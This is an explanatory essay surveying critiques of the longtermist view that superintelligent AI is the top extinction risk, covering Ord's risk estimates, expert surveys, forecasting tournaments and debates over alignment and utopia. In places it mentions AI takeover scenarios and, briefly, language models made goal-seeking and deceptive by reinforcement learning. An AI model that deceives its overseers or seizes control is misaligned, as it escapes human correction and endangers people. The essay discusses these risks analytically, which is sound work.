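# Critiques of the longtermist view that superintelligent AI is the greatest threat to human survival

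## What do longtermists say about superintelligence, and what is the complaint?

Longtermism is the view that influencing the long-term future for the better is a key moral priority of our time. The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill introduced the term in 2017 within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Many longtermists think that the surest way to help the long-term future is to prevent human extinction, and that the most likely cause of extinction is an artificial intelligence far more capable than people. Some have also written that such a machine, if it had the right goals, would make an immensely good future possible. Critics have attacked every part of this position, but they agree on little among themselves, and some fear AI as much as any longtermist does.

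### The terms

MacAskill distinguishes longtermism from strong longtermism, the view that the long-term future is *the* key priority and should settle the most important decisions. Critics usually mean the strong version. In *AGI and longtermist abstractions*, AlgorithmWatch, a European group that scrutinises automated decision-making, defines longtermism as the idea that far-future effects should dominate decisions, so that the probability of human extinction weighs more than, for example, building a hospital. Someone who accepts only the milder view can still choose to build the hospital.

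Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, coined "existential risk" in 2002 to mean a risk whose bad outcome would wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines it more briefly as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions cover more than extinction. A review, *Extinction of the human species* (2025), also lists irrecoverable collapse and some "more esoteric dystopian scenarios" as existential risks.

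The two definitions also differ over whose future is at stake. Bostrom's includes machines, so if AIs replaced every human being and then flourished, that would not necessarily count as an existential catastrophe. Under Ord's, it depends on how broadly one reads "humanity". According to *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks for the online magazine AI Frontiers, Bostrom's institute sometimes used a separate label, "hx-risk", for threats specifically to humans.

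Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Alignment means giving such a system goals that fit either what people want or what is good. What people want may not be good, but writers on both sides shift between the two meanings.

Émile Torres, a former longtermist and now one of the movement's most persistent critics, interprets "alignment" differently in *AI Safety, Explained* (2026). Torres argues that an existential catastrophe is by definition anything that stops a cosmic posthuman utopia from coming about. Since alignment means ensuring that a superintelligence causes no existential catastrophe, Torres concludes that an aligned superintelligence is one that brings about the utopia. This conclusion does not follow, because a machine that merely left the future open would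 also cause no existential catastrophe, without bringing about the utopia. The definition of existential catastrophe also depends on Torres's reading of "potential", which not every longtermist would accept.

### The longtermist case

In its simplest form, the longtermist argument is that people matter equally whenever they live, and far more people could live in the future than are alive now. Extinction would prevent all those future lives, so even a small cut in the chance of extinction is worth an enormous amount. Longtermists who focus on AI consider superintelligence the most likely cause of extinction. Ord, for example, puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from climate change.

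Extinction plainly harms the people it kills. The word "forfeit" implies a further loss, that trillions of other people never come to exist. Whether that is a loss depends on whether adding happy people makes the world better. Many longtermists say it does, because they accept the total view, on which one world is better than another if it contains more total wellbeing. Someone who rejects the total view can still dread extinction, but has much less reason to rank it so far above every other misfortune.

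How AI ranks among threats to human survival is a question of fact, and people can be very worried about AI without having any opinion on the trillions of people who might be born in the future. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, gives its research scientists' view that if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result will be "an unprecedented catastrophe". That forecast would be just as alarming to somebody who cared only about people alive today.

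Longtermists have one more reason to single out AI. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a friendly superintelligence would virtually eliminate natural dangers such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, and would reduce many of the dangers that people create. If he is right, work on making AI friendly would both remove the largest hazard and produce a tool against the rest.

### Torres's essay of 2021

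Torres was active in the movement from 2009 to 2019, according to *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), and still ranks high on a list of the most prolific contributors to the literature on existential risk. In July 2021 the magazine Current Affairs published Torres's *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, an early statement of the complaint for general readers.

Most of the essay is about climate change. It starts from a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype who has given large sums to existential-risk research. Tallinn told CNBC in late 2020 that climate change would not be an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario". Torres attributes this belief to longtermism and illustrates the reasoning with a choice between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty and benefiting 0.00000000001 percent of the 10²³ humans who, Bostrom estimates, could live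 in our region of the universe. That percentage of 10²³ is 10¹⁰, or ten billion people, so by this reasoning benefiting them takes priority over lifting the billion out of poverty.

This picture leaves out part of how longtermists reason. The ten billion are certain to benefit, whereas Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, the Oxford philosophers Torres is mainly answering, along with Bostrom, multiply the size of the future by a small change in the probability that it happens at all. But Torres also quotes a passage of theirs that is hard to dismiss. They write that when evaluating actions, one can often begin by ignoring all effects in the first hundred or even thousand years, because short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers".

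Torres turns to AI late and gives it about two paragraphs. Many longtermists, Torres says, believe that superintelligent machines are the greatest hazard to human survival, yet "seem convinced" that a friendly superintelligence would begin an age of unprecedented security and flourishing. Torres has Ord's figures as evidence that they believe in the hazard. The evidence that they expect such flourishing is thinner, because in the passages Torres quotes at that point, Bostrom and Tallinn promise only that other risks would shrink.

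Torres tells readers to care equally about people no matter when they exist, and writes near the end of the essay, "Care about the long term, I like to say, but don't be a longtermist." Torres rejects the move from caring about whoever will live to wanting as many people as possible to live.

The complaint in 2021 was that longtermists neglected global warming and poverty. In 2023, the news agency AFP, in *The fight over a ‘dangerous’ ideology shaping AI debate*, reported on critics who pointed instead to harms from AI itself, such as data theft and biased algorithms. This version of the complaint is now more familiar.

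### Five claims

Critics tend to deliver the whole indictment at once. It contains at least five claims.

1. The ranking of AI as the top threat rests on weak grounds. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the effective altruists' own forum, gives some of the usual reasons: experts overestimate risks from their own field, forecasts lose accuracy fast as the horizon lengthens, and the base rate for human extinction is zero. (The zero is the weakest of these, since nobody could be around to record any other figure. The post itself calls it "only mild comfort".)
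2. Longtermists assume that an aligned superintelligence would bring utopia, when it might bring something mediocre, or something good only for its owners.
3. The value that longtermists place on the far future is contestable. This covers the total view, the worth of lives inside computers, and the habit of multiplying tiny probabilities by gigantic populations.
4. Talk of extinction hides present harms, meaning the damage that AI systems already do. This is the distraction claim.
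5. The framing serves the people who promote it, by making their products look powerful or by winning them friendly regulation.

Each of these claims could be false even if the others are true. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were a tenth of Ord's estimate, a longtermist who expected a large enough future would still work on preventing one, so doubts about the probability don't defeat the case on their own. If people who never come to exist lose nothing, extinction would still kill everyone alive. And if aligned superintelligence proved disappointing, a misaligned one would be just as dangerous, but there would be one less reason to build superintelligence at all.

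The remaining claims concern the effects and motives of talk about superintelligence. Newspapers might drop stories about biased hiring software to make room for ones about killer machines. That would be a good reason to complain to editors, but it wouldn't be evidence about what the machines will do. Similarly, a company can profit from a warning that is true. Conversely, a fear of extinction might crowd out every other concern even if it is sincere and well argued.

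### The critics

Some critics study what AI does to people now. The best known is Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical-AI team until 2020. Time reports that she lost her job after refusing to take her name off a paper about the biases of large language models, which she wrote with the linguist Emily Bender and others. (She says Google fired her; Google says she resigned.) Torres used to believe in longtermism. David Thorstad, an analytic philosopher who once worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a centre of longtermist research, examines longtermists' own models to find the assumption behind their large estimates. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised existential-risk research from within the field; in 2021 they called its dominant school the "techno-utopian approach" and asked for rival approaches and more democracy. Hendrycks fears extinction from AI but rejects longtermist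 ethics. He founded the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that, according to Time, issued the 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In *Suicidal Compassion* he argues that people in AI companies who want to maximise total wellbeing might accept the end of humanity if enough blissful AIs took its place.

Hendrycks cites Torres on what longtermists want, and their views on this are similar. Hendrycks also thinks AI systems could become capable of causing human extinction in the near future, whereas Gebru thinks such talk is overblown. Knowing that someone is hostile to longtermism therefore doesn't help much in predicting whether they expect AI to kill people, and arguments that work against one kind of critic often don't apply to another.

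Many people hold views between those of the longtermists and their critics. AlgorithmWatch, in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), takes long-term risks seriously but objects when superintelligence gets "outsized attention" while existing models already need governing. Current Affairs, which had published Torres, later ran *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, which argues that AI clearly risks catastrophic harms, whether or not extinction is one of them.

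### The quarrel in autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic, saying both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking laboratories and governments to pace the technology. Franzen (2026) recounts these events in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* and says his own fear is of people who use AI to oppress, hurt and kill others.

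The left-wing press disagreed about the threat. Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) told readers of The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. Two days later, Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argued in Jacobin that when insiders say their product could end humanity, they mean that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. The science writer Philip Ball had already made the distraction claim in the title of his column, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). He added that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. By 1 October, Gebru, who had just won a Right Livelihood Award, was speaking of "regulatory capture", in which rules are bent to suit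 the firms they govern, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026).

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander disputes the theory that AI company leaders invented the danger to sell software. He points out that the leaders now giving these warnings gave the same ones before they had companies. That is a strong point against the sales-pitch theory, but a weaker one against Williams's complaint. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Unlike Seymour, who objects to these people talking about extinction at all, Williams objects that they are in no position to prevent it.

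The publicity around Coxon also drew attention to longtermism. Torres, who with Gebru had coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements they treat as one bundle, including longtermism, saw "what appears to be a coordinated effort" in that publicity. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* (2026) highlighted a Wall Street Journal report that Coxon had spent formative years in London's "rationalist" subculture, which is much concerned with extinction. His background does not settle whether the publicity was coordinated. The column called the popular versions of longtermism and related ideas absurd and said their prominence among people who fear AI gave its author pause, but it declined to conclude from this that AI is fine.

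The mathematician Timothy Gowers came to the subject from outside the movement. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical AI safety because he did not know how worried he ought to be. Until recently, his "anxiety of choice" had been climate change. He calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation, counting only people already born.

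## How high do longtermists rank superintelligence, and where do the numbers come from?

The critics are right that the best-known longtermist ranking has AI at the top. It comes from Ord's *The Precipice*, where he estimates the chance that each of several dangers will cause an existential catastrophe within about a century. Aird (2020), who gathered dozens of such estimates into a public database, lists these among Ord's figures:

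| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Other man-made dangers, including nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Total existential risk | 1 in 6 |

AI makes up more than half of Ord's total. He tells readers not to treat the numbers as objective or precise, because he only means them "to show the right order of magnitude". His figure for AI is three times higher than his figure for engineered pandemics, a difference that means very little if each could be off by a factor of ten. But it is a hundred times higher than his figures for nuclear war and climate change, and a tenfold error in either number would not close that gap.

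Ord also assumes that humanity will recognize these dangers and put real effort into reducing them. If it carries on as usual, he thinks the total risk is about twice as high.

### The 2008 survey

People who study these dangers were worried about superintelligence well before Ord's book. In July 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants at an Oxford conference for their best guesses about disasters before 2100, at three levels of severity. These are some of the median answers:

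| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

AI ties for first with nanotechnology weapons in the extinction column. In the column for a billion deaths, it ranks below war, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The participants seem to have thought that a superintelligence able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone, whereas most nuclear wars on that scale would leave survivors.

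Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results with a grain of salt. They dropped blank answers, some of which may have meant "zero", and that would push the medians up. Climate change was not on the list, though several people wrote in climate-induced disasters. The nanotechnology result is another reason for caution. The conference-goers put nanotechnology at the top of the list, but twelve years later Ord included it in a catch-all category that he put at 1 in 50. Ord and the conference-goers are different people, so this doesn't mean anyone changed their mind, but it does show that a room full of specialists can rate a risk much higher than a later specialist does.

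### What longtermists have said since

Ord reviewed his estimates in his talk *The Precipice Revisited*, almost four years after the book came out. He thought the risk from climate change had gone down because the world was no longer heading for the worst emissions scenario, and climate scientists had narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought nuclear risk had gone up because of the war in Ukraine and an arms treaty about to lapse. His verdict on AI was mixed because language models were not agents by nature, which made the classic takeover story less directly applicable, but the largest technology companies were now racing one another. He gave no new numbers, saying that he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed by that much.

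Language models may no longer reassure him. By November 2025, he was discussing models that reinforcement learning had made goal-seeking and even deceptive, according to the summary of a podcast interview, *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025).

MacAskill has, at least in the past, been much less alarmed than Ord. Aird's database lists his estimate of *all* existential risk this century as 1%, a tenth of Ord's figure for AI alone. In 2025 he and Fin Moorhouse published a paper on the "intelligence explosion", a burst of very fast progress once AI can improve AI. Its "grand challenges" include AI-enabled autocracies, new weapons, the governance of digital beings and a race for resources in space, as Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) note in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch. They object that the environmental impact of AI is missing. AI is still at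 the centre of MacAskill's concerns, but machines seizing control is only one of the things he wants people to prepare for.

### How people arrive at the numbers

Many of the estimates are personal judgments. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, told an interviewer in 2019 that failure to align AI would cut the expected value of the future by about 10%, and added, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number." He said he would give different numbers if asked again. Aird also records 50% from Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, and 0.05% from James Fodor, who was answering Ord and considered only one route to catastrophe. Those two estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, and the estimates aren't independent, since many of these people had seen each other's. The high end has not come down since. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the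 chance that "we all die" from smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) uses precedents rather than intuition. It looks at what share of species die out when a newly capable species appears, with cases such as the large animals that vanished shortly after humans arrived. The shares ranged from 0 to 67%, with a weighted arithmetic mean of 6.69%. The weighted geometric mean, which is less affected by a few very large values, was 0.524%. The choice of average therefore changes the result almost thirteenfold, and either figure assumes that AI is much like a new species.

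Survey researchers ask many experts the same question and usually report the median. This limits the effect of unusual answers but doesn't correct for ignorance that the experts share, and the results depend heavily on the wording. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reported a 20% chance of an AI "catastrophe" within five years, but it defined a catastrophe as at least a million deaths. Other researchers reserve the word for the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 times as many people.

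Forecasting tournaments add debate and incentives. The best known is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran in 2022. Its participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of forecasting shorter-range questions, mostly about geopolitics. They forecast alone at first, then in teams, and tried to persuade one another. A correct forecast of extinction can't be rewarded, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast.

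The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. But both groups rated AI the most likely cause of extinction, well ahead of nuclear war, which the experts put at 0.55% and the superforecasters at 0.074%. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on accepting Ord's estimate of 1 in 10.

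Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, may help explain why argument changed so little. They used language models to analyze the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, and found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed over forecasts and over what would cause what, but rarely over current facts. More data about today's systems can only partly settle such disagreements.

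The superforecasters' low figure looks weaker than it did in 2022. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. In a December 2024 survey, their median estimate for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey whose median forecast for the best result on a very hard mathematics benchmark was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%.

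How much this matters for extinction risk depends on why the superforecasters thought the risk was so low. If they expected AI to stay weak for decades, they should now raise their estimates. If they expected capable AI but doubted that it would kill everyone, Todd's results don't weaken their main reason for a low estimate.

More recent forecasts still attribute a large part of the danger to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that in mid-2026 the institute's expert panel gave a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 10% chance of such a catastrophe from any cause. The institute also collects forecasts from four leading AI models, whose medians were higher, at 12.3% and 19%. The models' forecasts differed too, with estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranging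 from 1.5% to 7.5%.

### The charge of false precision

Loi and colleagues think this kind of calculation "trades on false certainty". They argue that expected utility theory ideally uses frequencies observed over many trials, as with coin flips. Nobody has observed repeated trials of superintelligence, so a survey of AI scientists collects opinions. People then write those opinions as percentages and multiply them by the size of the future as if they were measurements.

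This is too strong as a claim about the theory. Leonard Savage, a statistician, worked out a version in 1954 for personal degrees of belief, and people have to act on such beliefs all the time. The practical objection is much stronger. Christiano said he would give a different number if asked again, and calculations that multiply such unstable estimates quickly become unreliable. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a largely admiring response to the book, also raises the worry that readers may anchor on a published figure and forget the caveats.

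The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them define an outcome, set a deadline and wait, but this doesn't work when the outcome is everyone's death. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) argues that even an accurate probability of doom may be of little use, because it is no guide to what to do about it. He recalls a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power without asking whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops.

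Defenders of numerical estimates reply that declining to give one is also a judgment. A government that pays for flood defences but spends nothing on AI safety acts as if the danger from AI were small, or as if nothing could be done about it, without having to defend either view. That is true, but spending nothing implies only that the danger falls below some threshold, and a government can decide that without choosing between 2% and 10%. The better argument for estimates is that they make disagreements visible. Fodor thought there was too little information for sensible estimates but published his anyway, largely to show how far they were from Ord's.

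Loi and colleagues also suspect that longtermists undercount dangers with long causal chains. In their example, human rights violations erode democracy, which leads to a failure of coordination and then to a society that can't deal with existential threats. They consider this path to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, though they admit that showing such a bias would take empirical research. Each added step does make a chain less likely. If four steps each have an even chance of following from the last, the whole chain has about a 6% chance. But a failing democracy could make pandemics, wars and AI all more dangerous at once, which is easy to miss when estimating each danger separately.

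Ord does account for this kind of effect, which he calls a risk factor. In Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020), he guessed that eliminating climate change would lower total existential risk by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, apparently counting the strain it puts on international relations and the effort it absorbs. The top of that range is ten times his figure for climate change as a direct cause. The table omits this indirect effect, and it has no comparable figure for democratic decline.

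### Why nuclear war and climate change rank so low

Ord's low figure for nuclear war rests on a factual judgment. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he said he knew of no scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction, and no solid account of how such a war would permanently end civilisation.

Ranking dangers by their chance of causing an existential catastrophe is a value judgement. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would be the worst event in history, but it would not count as an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered.

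The 2008 survey allows a rough check of how much this choice matters. If every disaster in the billion-death column short of extinction kills exactly one billion people, and the world population is 6.7 billion, the medians imply about 335 million expected deaths from AI and 157 million from nuclear war. AI therefore still ranks above nuclear war when lesser catastrophes are counted, although wars of all kinds together rank above both, at about 528 million. But this order depends on the assumed death toll, and nuclear war would rank above AI if a nuclear war short of extinction typically killed more than three billion people.

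In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal The Lancet published a list of 17 global threats to health that separates their ranking from their risk of causing extinction. Climate change, armed conflict and pandemics head the list, as McIntyre (2026) reports in *AI Leads List Of Threats To End Humanity By 2100*, so that article's headline is wrong. But only nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI carry a risk of extinction within 75 years. Climate breakdown becomes an extinction risk in later centuries, according to Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn*. The commission takes nuclear extinction more seriously than Ord does, on the grounds that famine would follow the war. It also worries about people using AI to do harm, for instance by making bioweapons, whereas Ord's 1 in 10 is for AI that is itself unaligned.

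## Do longtermists assume that an aligned superintelligence would bring utopia?

Ord's 1 in 10 is an estimate for AI with the wrong goals. Torres's 2021 essay quotes little about what longtermists expect from AI with the right goals, except promises that other risks would shrink. Longtermists have made stronger claims elsewhere. In some passages they say an aligned superintelligence would make a wonderful future possible, and in a few they come close to saying it would deliver one, which is what critics accuse them of assuming.

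### Bostrom's early papers

The most sweeping claims are more than twenty years old. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) wrote that it is hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help solve. He thought it could use advanced nanotechnology to eliminate disease, poverty, environmental destruction and "unnecessary suffering of all kinds". He also thought it could stop ageing or copy human minds into computers, and help create a world where people spend their lives on "joyful game-playing", relationships and personal growth. He concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", partly because it could then help with other dangers.

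He also argued that good goals would last. An agent judges its options by the goals it has now. If its top goal is to help people, it has no reason to turn itself into something that wants to hurt them, because that would make the help less likely. The argument covers only deliberate changes in a machine with a single explicit top goal. It applies much less neatly to today's language models, because developers train them instead of writing a top goal into them.

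The same paper describes several ways this could go wrong. The designers might build a machine that serves only themselves, or mistakenly build one that turns the earth into paperclip factories. The machine might also create a "false utopia", a world that looks attractive by today's standards but has permanently lost something people need in order to flourish. This last warning implies that a well-meant design would not necessarily lead to paradise.

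Critics also cite *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008), a piece of fiction in which a blissful being with a vast mind writes to present-day humanity as its "possible future self". The being asks its readers to use technology to secure life by conquering ageing and eventually moving their minds to "more durable media", to expand their minds beyond any human genius, and to replace the roots of suffering with lasting wellbeing.

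Torres takes the letter's phrase "paradise-engineering" as a sign that Bostrom sees utopia as an engineering problem, but the phrase is part of a warning. The narrator advises readers to "go easy" on paradise-engineering until they have the wisdom to do it right, fears that the pursuit of utopia will bring out the worst in them, and offers no blueprint. Torres still has a point, because the narrator is sure that every problem on the way has a solution, and explains guilt in Utopia as the knowledge that "we could have created Utopia sooner". The letter is good evidence that Bostrom finds a posthuman future attractive, but it never presents superintelligent AI as the means of reaching one, so it is poor evidence of what he expects from AI.

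### Yudkowsky and the company leaders

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who played a central part in founding the field of AI safety, has written of a "glorious transhumanist future", a phrase Torres quotes. His public warnings now concern the simpler matter of human survival. MIRI's *The Problem*, which he co-wrote, describes human extinction as the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like current methods. He may well still want the glorious future, but a reader who finds it repellent can accept the warning.

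The heads of AI companies write more freely about the benefits. In "The Intelligence Age" (2024), Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that triumphs such as fixing the climate and founding a space colony would eventually become commonplace. Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) suggested that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Amodei was describing what could happen if things went right, and he saw no strong reason to think that AI would by itself promote democracy and peace. According to Torres, Amodei's later essay "The Adolescence of Technology" predicts that within 3 to 8 years people will be able to modify their biology radically and upload their minds.

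None of this requires longtermism. An executive who cared only about people now alive would have the same reasons to look forward to a cure for cancer, and would also have a commercial motive to promote AI. So these essays show that this optimism is common among industry leaders, but they are weak evidence about what longtermists believe.

In *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, a column for the British magazine Prospect, Mudd presents the grand Silicon Valley utopia and the incomprehensible disaster as incompatible visions of the future. A person can consistently consider both possible, even though they can't both come true. Bostrom's 2003 paper forecasts that either could happen, depending on the machine's goals.

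### Torres's argument from definitions

Torres's argument of September 2026 depends less on finding the right quotation. Its first premise is that Bostrom defined an existential catastrophe as the loss of a cosmic posthuman utopia, and its second is that alignment means preventing a superintelligence from causing such a catastrophe. Torres infers that an "aligned" superintelligence is one that brings about the utopia, and that any other is "misaligned". Torres applies this to AI safety "as traditionally conceived", so the argument is mainly about the founders of the field.

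Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), the founding text, supports the first premise more than Torres's opponents might like. It sorts existential disasters into four kinds, and only one, the "bang", is sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life goes on, but humanity permanently loses its chance to develop into something posthuman. This could happen because a religious or ecological movement takes over the world and ends technological progress for good, or because the technology needed to become posthuman proves too difficult. Bostrom would count either case as an existential disaster even if people lived contentedly for a very long time. However, he thought crunches much less likely than bangs, and advised readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking.

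His other two kinds fit Torres's summary less well. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation arises but gradually loses nearly everything of value. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable". In one of Bostrom's shrieks, a small group of people controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. The machine takes over the world for them, and the future then reflects only their peculiar values. Bostrom calls this an existential disaster, even though posthumans exist and the superintelligence does exactly what its makers want.

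That example is also a problem for the second premise. Many researchers use "aligned" to mean that a system does what its developers or users intend. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of AI existential safety, defines an aligned system as one that behaves according to the values of a particular entity, such as a person or an institution. By that definition, a superintelligence that faithfully served a dictator would be aligned. The same history defines existential safety separately, as preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally significant as human extinction, so its definitions leave open whether aligning AI makes it safe.

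Even if both premises are true, the superintelligence need not bring about the utopia. People might use it to cure malaria, switch it off, and build their utopia a thousand years later by other means.

Torres has since improved this argument. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) describes people who want an "aligned" superintelligence because it would let them merge with machines and upload their minds. In November Torres predicted that a superintelligence "aligned" with the worldview of its makers would probably lead to the extinction of the biological human species. This fits the ordinary definition of alignment, since a system can follow its makers' values whatever those are. It also turns the argument into a factual claim about what the people building AI want and whether they would get it. That is an advantage over arguing from a definition, because surveys, company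 documents and the machines' actual instructions could provide evidence for or against the claim.

### The techno-utopian approach

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise the field more broadly. *Democratising Risk*, published in 2024 and first circulated in 2021, describes a "techno-utopian approach" based on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. They say its adherents believe that a future with the most advanced technology possible could contain enormous value, particularly through posthuman ways of living. Failing to realise that value would, in this view, be an existential catastrophe that people today have an overwhelming duty to prevent.

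They call this an "ideal type", a simplified model that actual thinkers match to different degrees, much as countries differ from the textbook picture of capitalism. This is a fair way to describe a school of thought, but it can't show what any particular longtermist believes.

Their best evidence comes from a later paper of Bostrom's, published in 2013. A central idea in it is "technological maturity", a level of technology that gives close to the highest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. Bostrom counts never reaching it as a type of existential catastrophe, even if progress merely levels off. Cremer and Kemp point out the odd result that a billion years of sustainable, equitable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, just as a nuclear war that soon killed everyone would be.

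Cremer and Kemp go too far when they say the definition makes the two outcomes morally equivalent. Murder and burglary are both crimes, but that doesn't make them equally bad. Still, Bostrom might group the two outcomes because a billion years of human life on Earth would include only a tiny fraction of the lives he thinks are possible. If ten billion people are alive at any time and each lives for a century, a billion years holds 10¹⁷ lives. Cremer and Kemp cite his estimate that the local supercluster of galaxies could support about 10³⁸ simulated people per century.

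The forum post *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* argues that a future of astronomical value is practically out of reach without AI, and that a global pause is therefore risky because it makes stagnation more likely. It recommends building safeguards while pushing towards beneficial AI.

The definition gives little reason for haste, though, because a crunch has to be permanent and a pause of fifty or even five hundred years is not. In 2002, Bostrom considered one argument for hurrying. If a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people alive today, then even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because almost everyone alive today would have died first. He called that "if" a loaded one and left the question unresolved. This argument rests on concern for the present generation, so a longtermist who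 counts all generations equally has less reason to accept it.

Cremer and Kemp find the same bias in Ord's policy advice. He considers AI the largest existential risk, yet *The Precipice* recommends research into aligned AI and does not recommend delaying or stopping AI development. They think this shows either a belief that the technology is coming anyway or an unstated wish to have it. Bostrom openly held the first belief in 2003, when he wrote that if superintelligence is feasible, people will probably build it sooner or later, a prediction someone can make with regret.

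### Longtermists who expect less

The clearest evidence against the charge is "No Easy Eutopia" (2025), in which MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a nearly ideal future is a narrow target, and that humanity could easily miss it even if it survives and becomes rich and free. One reason is that a single moral mistake could waste most of the value available. A society might be wonderful for its human citizens but treat conscious machines as property, or it might squander the resources of space by dividing them up badly.

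If the value of a future is the product of several factors, one failure can ruin the total, and small failures compound. With ten such factors, a future that reached 80% of the ideal on every one would have 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the greatest possible value. If the factors were added instead, doing badly on one would reduce only that factor's contribution.

MacAskill compares this shortfall with the danger of extinction by supposing, for illustration, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that, if it survives, the future will achieve 10% of its potential value. The expected loss from extinction is then 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best possible value. The expected loss from surviving but falling short is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as large. Someone who expected aligned superintelligence to bring the best possible future would put the second loss near zero.

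In these figures, MacAskill and Moorhouse measure success against the best feasible future. A world that reached 10% of it might have no poverty or disease, and most people alive today would call it a utopia. So they deny that a near-perfect future is likely by default, but not that a very pleasant one is. Their standard still relies on the enormous potential value that Cremer and Kemp object to, and anyone who thinks multiplication is the wrong way to combine moral goods can reject the argument that a near-perfect future is a narrow target.

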